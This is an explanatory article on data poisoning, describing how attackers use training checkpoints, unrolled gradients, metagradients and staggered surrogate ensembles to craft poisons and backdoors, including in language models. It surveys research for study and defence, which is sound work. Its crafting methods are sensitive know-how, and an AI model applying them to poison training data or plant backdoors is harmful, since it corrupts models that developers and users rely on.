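# How data poisoning attacks use training checkpoints to predict their effect on the final model

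## Data poisoning, training checkpoints and who can see them

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on the data misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes poisoning, which changes only the training data, from attacks on finished models, in which the attacker manipulates the inputs or edits the model itself.

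The poisoner therefore has to prepare the *poisons* (the added or altered examples) before the trained model exists, and predict how they will affect it. That effect also depends on everything else that happens in training. Many attackers make this prediction using *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model's state saved partway through training. Some checkpoints come from the *victim*, meaning the model under attack or the people who train it. Far more often they come from a *surrogate*, a model that the attacker trains or obtains as a stand-in.

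### How training produces checkpoints

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, its *weights*, which formulas lump together as $\theta$. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower a *loss*, a single number that is high when the model's outputs are far from what the training examples call for. The *gradient* of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, over and over:

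$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, usually in random order. One full pass through the data is called an epoch.

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and is trained on a dataset of nine numbers whose average is 0. The loss is the average squared distance between $w$ and those numbers, so the gradient is $2w$. If $w$ starts at 5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first step moves it to 4, the second moves it to 3.2, and later steps keep moving it towards 0. The sequence 5, 4, 3.2 and so on is the run's *trajectory*, and a checkpoint is a copy of one entry in that sequence.

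Developers save checkpoints largely so that they don't lose the run if it crashes. A checkpoint contains the model's weights and often the optimizer's state, such as the running averages of past gradients that the Adam optimizer keeps. The weights alone are enough to compute the model's losses and gradients at that point in training, but continuing the run exactly as it would have gone also requires the optimizer's state and the order of the remaining data.

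### What poisoners want

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks into three groups by goal, and Zhao and colleagues use much the same division. A targeted attack makes the trained model get one or a few chosen inputs wrong. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) give the example of a poisoned image classifier that labels a photograph of a parrot "dog" but still labels eagles and owls correctly. They use a *clean-label attack*, in which the poisons are slightly altered images whose labels still look right to a person.

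A backdoor attack makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Around 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, which was 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens (word fragments).

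An indiscriminate attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues used one to cut accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had only lowered it to 91%.

These categories come from work on image classifiers and fit language models less well. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that an attacker can have other goals when a model writes whole passages, such as inserting an insult into the output.

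Souly and colleagues could write their poisons without forecasting anything. Each document was a stretch of ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, and a model that trains on enough of these learns the pattern. An attacker needs a forecast when the poisons do not display the behaviour they are meant to cause. In the parrot attack, for example, no poison shows a parrot labelled as a dog. The attacker then has to compute the alterations, a process called *crafting*, which requires a set of model weights.

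### The bilevel problem

Write $D$ for the clean data and $P$ for the poisons. The attacker's goal becomes an *adversarial loss* $L_{\text{adv}}$, a number that is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. For the parrot it is the model's loss on that one photograph with the label "dog". For a backdoor it is the loss on triggered prompts paired with the desired outputs, and for an indiscriminate attack it is the ordinary test loss with its sign flipped. The attacker's task is then

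$$\min_{P} \; L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{train}}(D \cup P;\, \theta)$$

The attacker chooses the poisons $P$ so that a model trained to minimize its loss on the clean data and the poisons together also scores well on the attacker's test. The problem is *bilevel* because one minimization sits inside another. The attacker controls only $P$, which affects the test result only through the trained weights. A clean-label attacker must also limit how much each poison differs from a natural image.

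The attacker's problem can be solved exactly for the one-weight model, whose trained weight is the average of the data. Suppose the attacker may add one number $p$ to the nine and wants the trained weight to be 1. The nine numbers sum to 0, so the average of all ten is $p/10$, and the attacker should choose $p = 10$. This requires no checkpoint because a formula gives the trained weight directly from the data.

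Deep networks have no such formula. The only general way to learn $\theta^*(P)$ is to train on $P$, so an attacker who tried poisons one at a time would need a full training run for each. Gradients would make the search much faster, but the attacker needs the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the poisons, and computing it means differentiating through every step of training. Huang and colleagues put a full run in their setting at roughly 100,000 steps. The straightforward method of differentiation stores the intermediate results of every operation, which Engstrom and colleagues say would take terabytes even for MNIST, a toy dataset of handwritten digits.

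In 2020 Huang and colleagues called the full problem intractable, which is no longer quite right. Engstrom and colleagues devised an algorithm that saves a few states of the run and recomputes the rest as needed, which gives exact gradients through thousands of training steps for models with billions of parameters. These gradients were little use by themselves. For standard training routines they were often infinite and generally didn't show which way to change the data, because a tiny change can make a long run end quite differently. Engstrom and colleagues got their CIFAR-10 result after redesigning the training routine so that its outcome varies smoothly with the data, which a poisoner usually can't do to a victim's training.

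There is also the matter of which run to differentiate through. The victim's starting weights and batch order are random, and the attacker normally knows neither. Call that randomness $r$, and let $\theta_T(P, r)$ be the weights when training stops after $T$ steps. What the attacker really wants to minimize is an average over runs:

$$\min_{P} \; \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\, L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_T(P, r)) \,\big]$$

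Poisons optimized for one value of $r$ can work poorly for others. Huang and colleagues found that poisons crafted on a single surrogate network overfitted to that network's weights at that epoch and failed to steer freshly initialized networks. Attackers therefore approximate by taking one or more checkpoints and estimating how the poisons would move the weights from there, for example by simulating a couple of training steps. They hope that the estimate holds for the rest of the run and for other runs.

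### Four levels of access

How good the approximation can be depends a good deal on whose checkpoints the attacker has.

| Access | Checkpoints in the attacker's hands | What the attacker still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates only | Snapshots of the attacker's own stand-in models | The victim's starting weights and batch order, often its architecture |
| Known starting point | The public model that the victim will fine-tune | Every step of the fine-tuning |
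| Published run | Snapshots along an open pretraining run | Whether anyone will train onward from one of them, and on what |
| Live view | The victim's current weights, during training | The steps still to come |

Most published attacks use surrogate checkpoints. Cinà and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most poisoning attacks without full knowledge of the victim relied on surrogates and on *transfer*, the hope that poisons made for one model will work on another. The crafted attacks of the past two years mostly do the same. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) consider a dataset owner who wants to find out whether someone trained a model on her text and who knows only that model's tokenizer and architecture. They crafted poisons on a language model they had pretrained themselves, then trained a second model from a different random start. The poisons still worked on the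 second model, at under 0.005% of the training tokens.

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, likewise assume an attacker with full access to a proxy model and none to the target. In their main image experiments, however, the attacker has an easier task. They computed the poisons on a small classifier trained for ten epochs, then returned to epoch nine of the same run, keeping the optimizer's state, and retrained only the last epoch on the altered data. When they moved poisons between two different architectures, the effect was weak and uneven.

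An attacker can have better access to the checkpoint when the victim is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. If that model is a public download, the attacker can get the same file. Huang and colleagues describe a 2018 attack by Shafahi and colleagues that assumed this access. It altered images until the pretrained network represented them almost as it represented the target, and it stopped working if the victim trained from scratch, because the representation it relied on was no longer there. *DPOison-VL* (2026) is a current example of an attack on fine-tuning. It targets models that handle both images and text, and poisons direct preference optimization, a kind of fine-tuning on pairs of answers with one marked as better. The attack approximates the victim's whole fine-tuning run by a single gradient step from the starting checkpoint, because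 differentiating through the full run takes too much computation.

A starting checkpoint is a copy of the victim's model only at step zero of the training run. An attacker can get later checkpoints only if the developer publishes them or the attacker gains access to the developer's systems.

#### Open runs

Several developers publish their training checkpoints. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a suite of research language models with intermediate checkpoints. All the models were trained on data in the same order, and researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact data that came before it. The checkpoints are close together early in training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used those at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then at wider intervals up to step 143,000. According to *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024), BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter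 model, also has public intermediate checkpoints, but only at that size.

Among later models, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) singles out several for their relatively dense checkpoints: OLMo 2 at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, Olmo 3 at 7 billion, and Amber and Crystal from the LLM360 project. *Olmo 3* (2025) announces the release of every intermediate checkpoint, along with the tokens used to train the base model. Two releases from autumn 2026 appear to have more widely spaced checkpoints. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) offers checkpoints from each major stage of training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) offers major intermediate checkpoints, but users must agree to an acceptable-use policy before downloading them, and their agreement is recorded.

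An attacker cannot poison a training run that has already finished. Its checkpoints would still help in attacking someone who resumes training from one of them, since they would then be part of the victim's own training trajectory. If a developer reuses the recipe to train a new model, the old checkpoints are only very good surrogates for that model's own.

Five searches of arXiv in 2026 turned up no attack that optimized its poisons on an open run's intermediate checkpoints. The closest work is by Souly and colleagues, who resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway checkpoint, after 71,000 batches, with poisons mixed into the data. They could resume the run faithfully because Pythia's developers had also published the code and the optimizer states. The poisons were meant to create a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. But they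 were fixed text, and the checkpoint was used only to test them without pretraining a model from scratch.

Other work with open recipes also used ready-made poisons. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated two known backdoors in the same pretraining run as other experiments. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) trained OLMo-style models and measured the effect of gibberish and of unprompted French at several checkpoints.

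Five searches are not many, and a failed attempt might never have been published. Such an attack may also be hard to carry out. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that Infusion changed behaviour reliably only on images, and that its effects shrank further as transformers and language models trained for longer. Fixed poisons work without any checkpoint. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has no access to weights, training code or the data pipeline, and who only posts comments on web pages. It estimates that about 0.13% of documents in a large web crawl could carry such a comment into the final training set.

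The rarest kind of access is a live view of the victim's weights during training. An insider might have it, or a participant in a scheme that shares the current model among many trainers. An attacker with this access can revise the poisoned data as the weights change.

### Tampering with saved weights

"Checkpoint poisoning" can also mean an attack on the checkpoint itself. The *Checkpoint Poisoning* entry in AATMF, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, uses the phrase for interference with the places where developers store saved weights and optimizer states, and with the software that loads them. Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the victim trains on bad data with its own procedure, from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure and hands over the resulting model.

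In the second sort of attack, the attacker alters the model's weights directly instead of working through the victim's training data. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) showed that an attacker could publish altered weights whose backdoor survived the user's fine-tuning. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) described a way to patch a model's weights through the Python file format that many people use to store models. The attacker still has to do some forecasting if the user will fine-tune the altered weights, because the backdoor then has to survive training that the attacker does not control.

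Model replacement and data poisoning also require different defences. To stop an attacker from replacing a good model with a bad one, *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends checksums and signed checkpoints at each stage of development. These don't protect against poisoned data, because a victim who unknowingly trains on it will still sign the resulting model. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes cryptographic records of the whole training process. It acknowledges the same limit and leaves the search for malicious examples to separate detection methods.

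## Predicting a poison's effect by simulating training from a checkpoint

The most direct way to predict a poison's effect is to train on it briefly. The attacker copies the weights from a checkpoint, takes a few training steps on data that include the poison, and measures the adversarial loss. Each step is a chain of simple calculations, so the attacker can differentiate backwards through the steps to find which small change to the poison would have lowered the loss. The attacker makes that change and repeats the process. Researchers call this *unrolling* and write $K$ for the number of simulated steps.

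### Two steps at a time

In 2020 Huang and colleagues set $K$ to 2. Write $\theta_0$ for the checkpoint's weights and $P_i$ for the poisons after $i$ rounds of crafting. One round is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\theta_1 &= \theta_0 - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(D \cup P_i;\, \theta_0) \\
\theta_2 &= \theta_1 - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(D \cup P_i;\, \theta_1) \\
P_{i+1} &= P_i - \beta \, \nabla_{P} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)
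\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines are the ordinary gradient descent steps the victim would take. The third line changes the poisons to lower the adversarial loss after those two steps, and the crafting rate $\beta$ sets the size of the change. The attacker then discards $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, which were needed only to predict the poisons' effect.

Huang and colleagues ran 60 such rounds on CIFAR-10 images. Each two-step simulation used only two small batches, so in each round they repeated it until it had gone through the whole dataset. They also averaged over 24 surrogate models at different stages of training, and after every update they reduced any alteration that had become too visible. The victims trained their models from scratch for 200 epochs. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the attacks succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the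 two classes involved. When the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network that the attacker also had, about 25 poisoned images among 50,000 were enough for a 100% success rate.

The hard part of each round is the gradient in the third line, because the poisons affect $\theta_2$ through both steps. The chain rule splits the gradient into one term per step:

$$\frac{d L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_K)}{d P} = \sum_{t=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_K)}{\partial \theta_t} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial P}$$

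Here $\partial \theta_t / \partial P$ is the direct effect of the poisons on the weights during step $t$ alone. The other factor is how much that change in the weights affects the final adversarial loss, after the remaining steps have amplified or weakened the change. A computer calculates these factors by working backwards from the last step.

### A worked example

Take a model that predicts $\theta x$ and whose loss on each example is half the squared error. It trains on one clean point, $(1, 1)$, and one poison, $(1, p)$. The gradient of the total loss is $2\theta - 1 - p$, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each step gives

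$$\theta_{\text{new}} = 0.8\,\theta + 0.1\,(1 + p)$$

The attacker wants $\theta$ to end up at 2, so the adversarial loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 2)^2$. Suppose the checkpoint has $\theta = 0$ and the poison starts at $p = 1$. The first simulated step moves $\theta$ to 0.2 and the second moves it to 0.36.

The attacker then works backwards from $\theta = 0.36$, where the slope of the adversarial loss is $0.36 - 2 = -1.64$. Raising $p$ by one unit adds 0.1 to $\theta$ in the second step, which contributes $-0.164$ to the gradient. It also adds 0.1 in the first step, but the second step shrinks that to 0.08, for a contribution of $-0.131$. The total is $-0.295$. Because this gradient is negative, the attacker raises $p$, and a crafting rate of 1 moves it from 1 to 1.295.

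This model is simple enough to check the forecast. Full training takes $\theta$ to $(1 + p)/2$, and the true gradient of the adversarial loss at $p = 1$ is $-0.5$. Short simulations give the following:

| Steps simulated | Gradient from $\theta = 0$ | Gradient from $\theta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| 2 | −0.295 | −0.18 |
| 5 | −0.446 | −0.336 |
| 10 | −0.494 | −0.446 |
| Full training | −0.5 | −0.5 |

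Every entry has the right sign, so even one step is enough to show that $p$ should go up. But the entries are too small in magnitude, and their sizes differ between the two checkpoints. For example, an attacker who raised $p$ until a two-step simulation from $\theta = 0$ forecast 2 would stop at about 10.1, when the correct poison is 3. A victim trained to the end on 10.1 would finish near 5.6.

Overshooting matters less in an attack on a classifier, because the target image only has to cross the classifier's decision boundary and the limit on visible changes also restrains the poisons. A forecast for a single weight can only point up or down, but having many weights can introduce a different error. A real network learns some patterns in a few steps and others over thousands, and a two-step simulation misses most of the slow effects. It may therefore favour the wrong alterations as well as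 misjudge their size.

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the simulation was useful for deciding how to change the poisons but predicted poorly whether they would work. In one experiment, they altered images of frogs to make a network classify a particular aeroplane as a frog. Their adversarial loss drops below zero when the network makes that mistake. During crafting, the average loss after two simulated steps fell from about 9 to about 4 in the first 25 rounds and then levelled off. This was still above zero, so the simulation predicted that the attack would fail. But the poisons' small effects added up over a full training run, and the poisons kept getting more effective for up to 200 rounds of crafting.

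### How far to look ahead

Huang and colleagues also varied $K$. One step gave clearly weaker poisons, values from 2 to 9 gave about the same success rate, and 12 was slightly better. They recommended 2 because it required the least computation of the settings that worked well.

In 2019, Shaban and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the error of a $K$-step gradient shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows. Huang and colleagues' theoretical case for stopping early relies partly on this proof, which they took to mean that the first few steps capture most of the gradient. That follows only if the error shrinks quickly. In the worked example, starting from $\theta = 1$, the error shrinks exponentially but only by a fifth per step, so two steps still miss 64% of the gradient.

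Huang and colleagues also argue against long simulations because rounding errors grow with each step differentiated, citing 2015 work by Maclaurin and colleagues. A long simulation can also overfit the poisons to chance details of the one training run it follows. They argue that a small $K$ helps because the forecast is too crude to pick up those details.

The test of $K$ can't settle how much longer simulations would help, because it stopped at 12, a tiny fraction of a full run.

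### Running training backwards

Attackers had tried longer simulations before, but the usual way to poison simple models in the mid-2010s was to skip the simulation and use the fact that the training gradient is zero once training has finished. Differentiating that condition directly gives the poison's effect on the trained weights, which is exactly $-0.5$ in the worked example. But this method requires training to converge almost perfectly, and it involves solving a system with as many equations as the model has weights, which ruled out deep networks.

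Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, replaced the condition with a simulation of 60 to 200 training steps. The backward pass now needed the weights at every step, because the factors that were a constant 0.8 and 0.1 in the worked example depend on the current weights in a neural network. Storing the weights from every step would have taken too much memory, so they kept only the final weights and recovered the earlier ones during the backward pass by adding back the gradient that each step had subtracted.

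This works only approximately for plain gradient descent. The step from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ subtracted the gradient at $\theta_1$, but the attacker no longer has $\theta_1$, so the published procedure uses the gradient at $\theta_2$ instead. In the worked example, it goes from 0.36 to 0.232 rather than 0.2. The error is harmless there, but in a network the procedure differentiates at slightly wrong weights, and the errors can build up over many steps.

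The attack worked well against simple models. On a spam-filtering dataset, poisons making up 15% of the training data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and that of a neural network with ten hidden units to 25%. On a dataset of handwritten digits, poisons making up less than 6% of the training data almost doubled a linear classifier's error.

Muñoz-González and colleagues added 10 poisons to a training set of 1,000 digit images and trained a convolutional network with over 450,000 weights. The network's error barely rose, while a linear classifier's error in the same test rose from 2% to 4.3%. They suggested that deep networks might be more resistant to poisoning, but stressed that this was a small first experiment.

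Huang and colleagues succeeded three years later with only two steps, but this doesn't prove that short simulations are better, because the two attacks had different goals. Changing a deep network's answer on one chosen image is much easier than lowering its accuracy on everything. When Huang and colleagues tried the second goal, they too raised the error by only a few percentage points. Their attack also used many surrogates and many more poisons.

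### Metagradient descent

Lowering a deep network's overall accuracy remained difficult until 2025, when Engstrom and colleagues differentiated through the complete training run. They call the result a *metagradient*, the gradient of the trained model's performance with respect to some part of the training set-up, here the poisons. Metagradient descent uses this gradient to adjust the set-up, usually to lower the loss, but an attacker can adjust the poisons to raise it.

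#### Rebuilding the past from checkpoints

Their algorithm, REPLAY, also works backwards from the last step, but it recovers earlier weights by repeating training instead of reversing it. If the batch order and every other source of randomness are fixed, training from the same checkpoint always gives the same result. In the worked example, an attacker who has saved $\theta_0 = 0$ and needs $\theta_1$ repeats the first step and gets exactly 0.2.

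Suppose a run has 1,000 steps. REPLAY first trains the model, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. To begin the backward pass, it loads the checkpoint from step 900 and retrains the last hundred steps, saving every tenth state. Then it loads step 990 and retrains the last ten steps, saving every state. It differentiates through those ten steps, deletes their states, then loads step 980 and does the same for the ten steps from there to step 990. It continues this way back to the start, never holding more than about 30 states at once.

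Other fields also use the method. *GUILD* (2026), for instance, uses REPLAY to estimate how much each demonstration helps a system that learns by imitation.

#### Making training smooth

Exact gradients through a standard training routine were little use, because its outcome changes so erratically with the data. To find smoother routines, Engstrom and colleagues measured how steadily the outcome responds. Let $f(P)$ be the loss of a model trained on poisons $P$, let $v$ be some direction in which to alter them, and let $h$ be a small number. Their measure is

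$$S = \left| \frac{f(P + 2hv) - 2f(P + hv) + f(P)}{h^2} \right|$$

$S$ compares the effect of a small alteration with that of a second one in the same direction. A training routine is *metasmooth* if the two effects are similar, which makes $S$ small. A related score, based on the weights, compares whole training routines. It is calculated by adding random noise to 1,000 training images at two strengths, training on the original images and on each noisy version, and checking whether each weight keeps moving in the same direction as the noise grows.

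Standard training routines scored badly on smoothness. Widening the layers, making the final output smaller, and moving the normalization layers ahead of the network's nonlinear functions improved it. The smoothest routines lost only a little accuracy, and metagradients were much more effective at changing their outcome.

#### The attack on CIFAR-10

In Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, the attacker could replace 1,000 of 40,000 training images, or 2.5%. The poisons began as ordinary images. In each round, the researchers trained a new model on the poisoned training set for 12 epochs, computed the metagradient of its loss on held-out images, and adjusted the poisons to raise that loss. The attack reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. The best earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, which involves choosing bad weights and then searching for poisons that make training settle on them, reduced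 it by less than one point. Its inventors had reported a larger drop, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their own requirement that poisons be valid images.

The main reason to doubt that the attack would work on a real victim was the smoother training routine, which a victim has no reason to adopt. Engstrom and colleagues put the same poisons into the training data of an ordinary version of the network, and its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. The attack lost some strength but was still far more damaging than its predecessor. An attacker can apparently make the forecast on a smooth surrogate and use the poisons against a different network, at least when the two are very similar.

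The experiment also weakens the argument that exact gradients overfit to one run. Each gradient was exact for a single run, but every round started from new random weights and a new batch order, so the poisons had to work across all the runs. The overfitting may have come from reusing the same run rather than from the length of the simulation.

It is still hard to say how much of the gain came from looking further ahead in training, because Engstrom and colleagues also placed fewer limits on their poisons. They allowed any valid image with any label, while Huang and colleagues required poisons to look like normal, correctly labelled pictures. Engstrom and colleagues also did not repeat their attack with a two-step gradient. Their approach takes a lot of compute, since every update to the poisons requires at least one complete training run.

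### Metagradients for language models

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so unrolling needs another way to turn a gradient into new text. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) gave every training example a weight, normally 1, that multiplies its loss. The metagradient with respect to this weight estimates whether the finished model would be closer to the goal if that example had counted for more. They used these estimates as rewards to train a second language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles in ways that had the desired effect.

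Their main goal was to make training on the paraphrases draw a QR code in the weights of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They picked a 21-by-21 square of weights and aimed to raise some and lower others so that the changes formed the code. They computed each reward by simulating 96 training steps on about 98,000 paraphrases. After 200 rounds, training GPT-2 on the paraphrases produced a code that a phone could scan. They ran this experiment only once.

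A smaller version of the experiment, with the number 67 in a patch of 6 by 7 weights, compared simulations of 1, 8 and 96 steps, always judging the result after 96 steps of real training. Longer simulations gave steadier results and tended to do better, though the link between length and performance was weak. Only a 96-step simulation produced a perfect image, on a second attempt with different articles. When the goal was instead to shrink a whole matrix of weights, the one-step version stopped improving early.

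The choice of optimizer mattered more than the number of steps. The method worked when the simulation used Adam and failed when it used plain gradient descent, even if the final model trained with Adam. For a single step of plain gradient descent, the metagradient is essentially the dot product of two gradients, one from the training example and one from the goal. Adam rescales the step for each weight according to past gradients, so an attacker who simulates the wrong optimizer may mispredict an example's effect even one step ahead.

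Thrush and colleagues warn that the technique could be used for poisoning attacks, though this was not one. The paraphrases that hid the 67 still read like normal paraphrases of Wikipedia, so a person checking the data would have had little reason to suspect them.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) offers further evidence against very short simulations. Driss and colleagues learned how much weight to give each example when training reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. To save computation in some experiments, they split each training run into 10 or 20 segments and differentiated through one segment at a time, starting each from the checkpoint at the end of the previous one. This still worked, but the results became significantly worse when the segments were only a few steps long. They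 suspect that such short segments explain some earlier failures of the approach.

This is consistent with the image experiments, in which two steps did as well as nine, because nine steps is also very few. It suggests that hundreds of steps could still help even if results plateau at small $K$. It's uncertain whether the same holds for poisoning, since improving a model's data is a different task from hiding an attack in it.

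An attacker can also predict a poison's effect without the gradient. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, and asked which examples an attacker should poison if the number is fixed. Depending on the choice, the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% with everything else the same. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B a few hundred times on different sets of poisons, measured the success of each set, and trained a small text model to predict it. They then used the text model to rank millions of other sets and tested the most promising ones by fine-tuning on them.

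On average, the sets they found succeeded 30 percentage points more often than those chosen using the best estimate that scores each poison separately. Scoring poisons separately misses how they interact. Two strong examples may duplicate each other's effect, and two weak ones may do more together than apart. As Muhamed and colleagues point out, more accurate scores don't fix this, so even an exact metagradient would have the same weakness if the attacker computed it once and took the highest-scoring examples. This is less of a problem for metagradient descent, because it recomputes the gradient each time the set changes.

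Interactions between poisons may also matter less for crafted images than for selected text. Huang and colleagues crafted 5,000 poisons together and then used a random 500 of them. These worked better than 500 poisons crafted as a set, so the poisons were effective without the rest of their group.

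## Averaging predictions over several models and training stages

An attacker who simulates training from a checkpoint learns how to change a poison for that checkpoint's weights, but the victim's weights will be different. He, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* that retraining a deep network can produce very different weights each time, because many settings of the weights fit the same data well. The weights also change within a single run, so the same network responds differently to an image at epoch 5 than at epoch 50.

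Suppose an attacker can change only one of two pixels. Changing pixel A lowers the adversarial loss by 1 at one checkpoint, because of some quirk in those weights, and has no effect at any other. Changing pixel B lowers the loss by 0.3 at every checkpoint. An attacker who crafts the poison using only that one checkpoint will choose A, and the poison will fail at all the others. Averaged over ten checkpoints, including that one, the reduction is 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B, so an attacker who uses the average will choose B.

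Real images have thousands of pixels, and crafting takes dozens of rounds, so a poison crafted on one checkpoint can become tailored to many of that checkpoint's quirks. This is a form of overfitting in which the attacker fits the poisons to a sample of models instead of fitting a model to a sample of data. As with ordinary overfitting, the remedy is a larger and more varied sample, in this case of models.

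Other attacks have used several surrogate models at once. Cinà and colleagues mention two, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope, that craft poisons against a group of networks in the hope that the poisons will transfer better. In 2020, Huang and colleagues also varied how long each surrogate had trained. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), this makes the poisons more likely to influence the victim model throughout training.

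### Twenty-four staggered surrogates

Before crafting starts, Huang and colleagues train 24 surrogates from different random weights. The first trains for one epoch, the second for two, and so on up to 24. Each round of crafting then has four steps:

1. Copy each surrogate's weights, simulate two training steps on the poisoned data, and measure the adversarial loss.
2. Average the 24 losses and change the poisons to lower the average.
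3. Discard the copies and train each original surrogate for one more epoch on clean data.
4. Restart any surrogate that has reached the end of its run from new random weights.

If $\theta_2^{(m)}$ stands for the weights of surrogate $m$ after its two simulated steps, the second step is

$$P_{i+1} = P_i - \frac{\beta}{24} \, \nabla_P \sum_{m=1}^{24} L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta_2^{(m)}\big)$$

The 24 surrogates are a small sample of the victim's possible training runs. Because the surrogates are staggered, every round includes models from early, middle and late in training. A change that helps at only one stage therefore has little effect on the average.

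Restarting the surrogates enlarges the sample of random starts used to craft the poisons. If each run lasts 24 epochs, a surrogate restarts two or three times over 60 rounds of crafting, so 24 surrogates provide about 80 random starts instead of 24.

Huang and colleagues tested both parts of this design. Poisons crafted on a single surrogate were ineffective. The success rate rose with more surrogates and levelled off at around 24. In a separate test across 100 victim training runs, poisons crafted without new random starts succeeded 51% of the time, and restarting raised this to 60%. Huang and colleagues call the improvement modest but significant, but even if each condition had 100 runs, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points, so the 9-point gap could be due to chance.

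The test of ensemble size also does not show why more surrogates help. A larger staggered ensemble contains both more random starts and more stages of training, and Huang and colleagues did not vary the two separately.

Averaging made the crafting repeatable. Six sets of 500 poisons, each crafted with a different random seed, produced almost identical spreads of adversarial loss across the 300 victims trained on each set. Within each set, though, the attack succeeded on only about half of the victims, so the outcome still depended on chance events in the victim's training.

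Unlike the victims, the surrogates also never trained on the poisons outside the two simulated steps, and they trained for up to 24 epochs rather than 200. The difference in length may have mattered less than it appears, because in another experiment the victims fitted their training data almost perfectly by about epoch 50. The surrogates therefore covered roughly half of the period in which the victims were still learning quickly.

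#### The same idea with a known starting point

*MetaCloak* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used staggered surrogates to stop anyone from fine-tuning an image generator on a person's photos to produce fake pictures of them. The protector makes faint changes to the photos before publishing them, so that a generator fine-tuned on them produces distorted images.

The victims here start from a public model, Stable Diffusion, so the surrogates don't need different random starts. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of it as surrogates, each for a different number of steps. Each round of crafting picks one surrogate at random and simulates one training step on it. That surrogate then trains on the altered photos, which makes it more like a real victim than a surrogate that sees only clean data.

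The attack was scored by how confidently a face detector found a face in the generated images, with lower scores being better. The victims blurred, cropped and flipped the photos before training. The staggered surrogates lowered the average score from 0.879 to 0.787. On their own, random blurs, crops and flips during crafting lowered it to 0.515, and combining the two methods lowered it to 0.432.

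The surrogates helped a little in both comparisons, by 0.08 to 0.09. Some of that gain may not be due to staggering. The score of 0.879 matches that of an earlier method in the paper's tests, which used one surrogate but also trained it on a mixture of clean and altered photos.

### Poisons made of words

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, applied the approach to text. They aimed to make a phrase chosen by the attacker trigger a particular error without including that phrase in any poisoned example. In one attack, a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative learns to label any review positive if it mentions "James Bond: No Time to Die". A victim who notices the error cannot find the poisoned examples by searching the training data for the title.

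In one attack, researchers simulated one training step to forecast a poison's effect. They averaged the gradient over many random batches, because the attacker can't know which other examples will share a batch with the poison. They also averaged it over several clean models trained with different random seeds and stopped at different epochs.

The attacker can't apply the resulting gradient to words directly, but language models represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient shows how the adversarial loss would change if the embedding at some position in the poison moved a little. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the current token at position $i$ and $e'$ is that of a possible replacement, swapping them changes the loss by approximately

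$$(e' - e_i) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} L_{\text{adv}}$$

The current token is the same for every candidate, so the attacker can rank the whole vocabulary by the dot product $e' \cdot \nabla_{e_i} L_{\text{adv}}$ and look for the lowest values.

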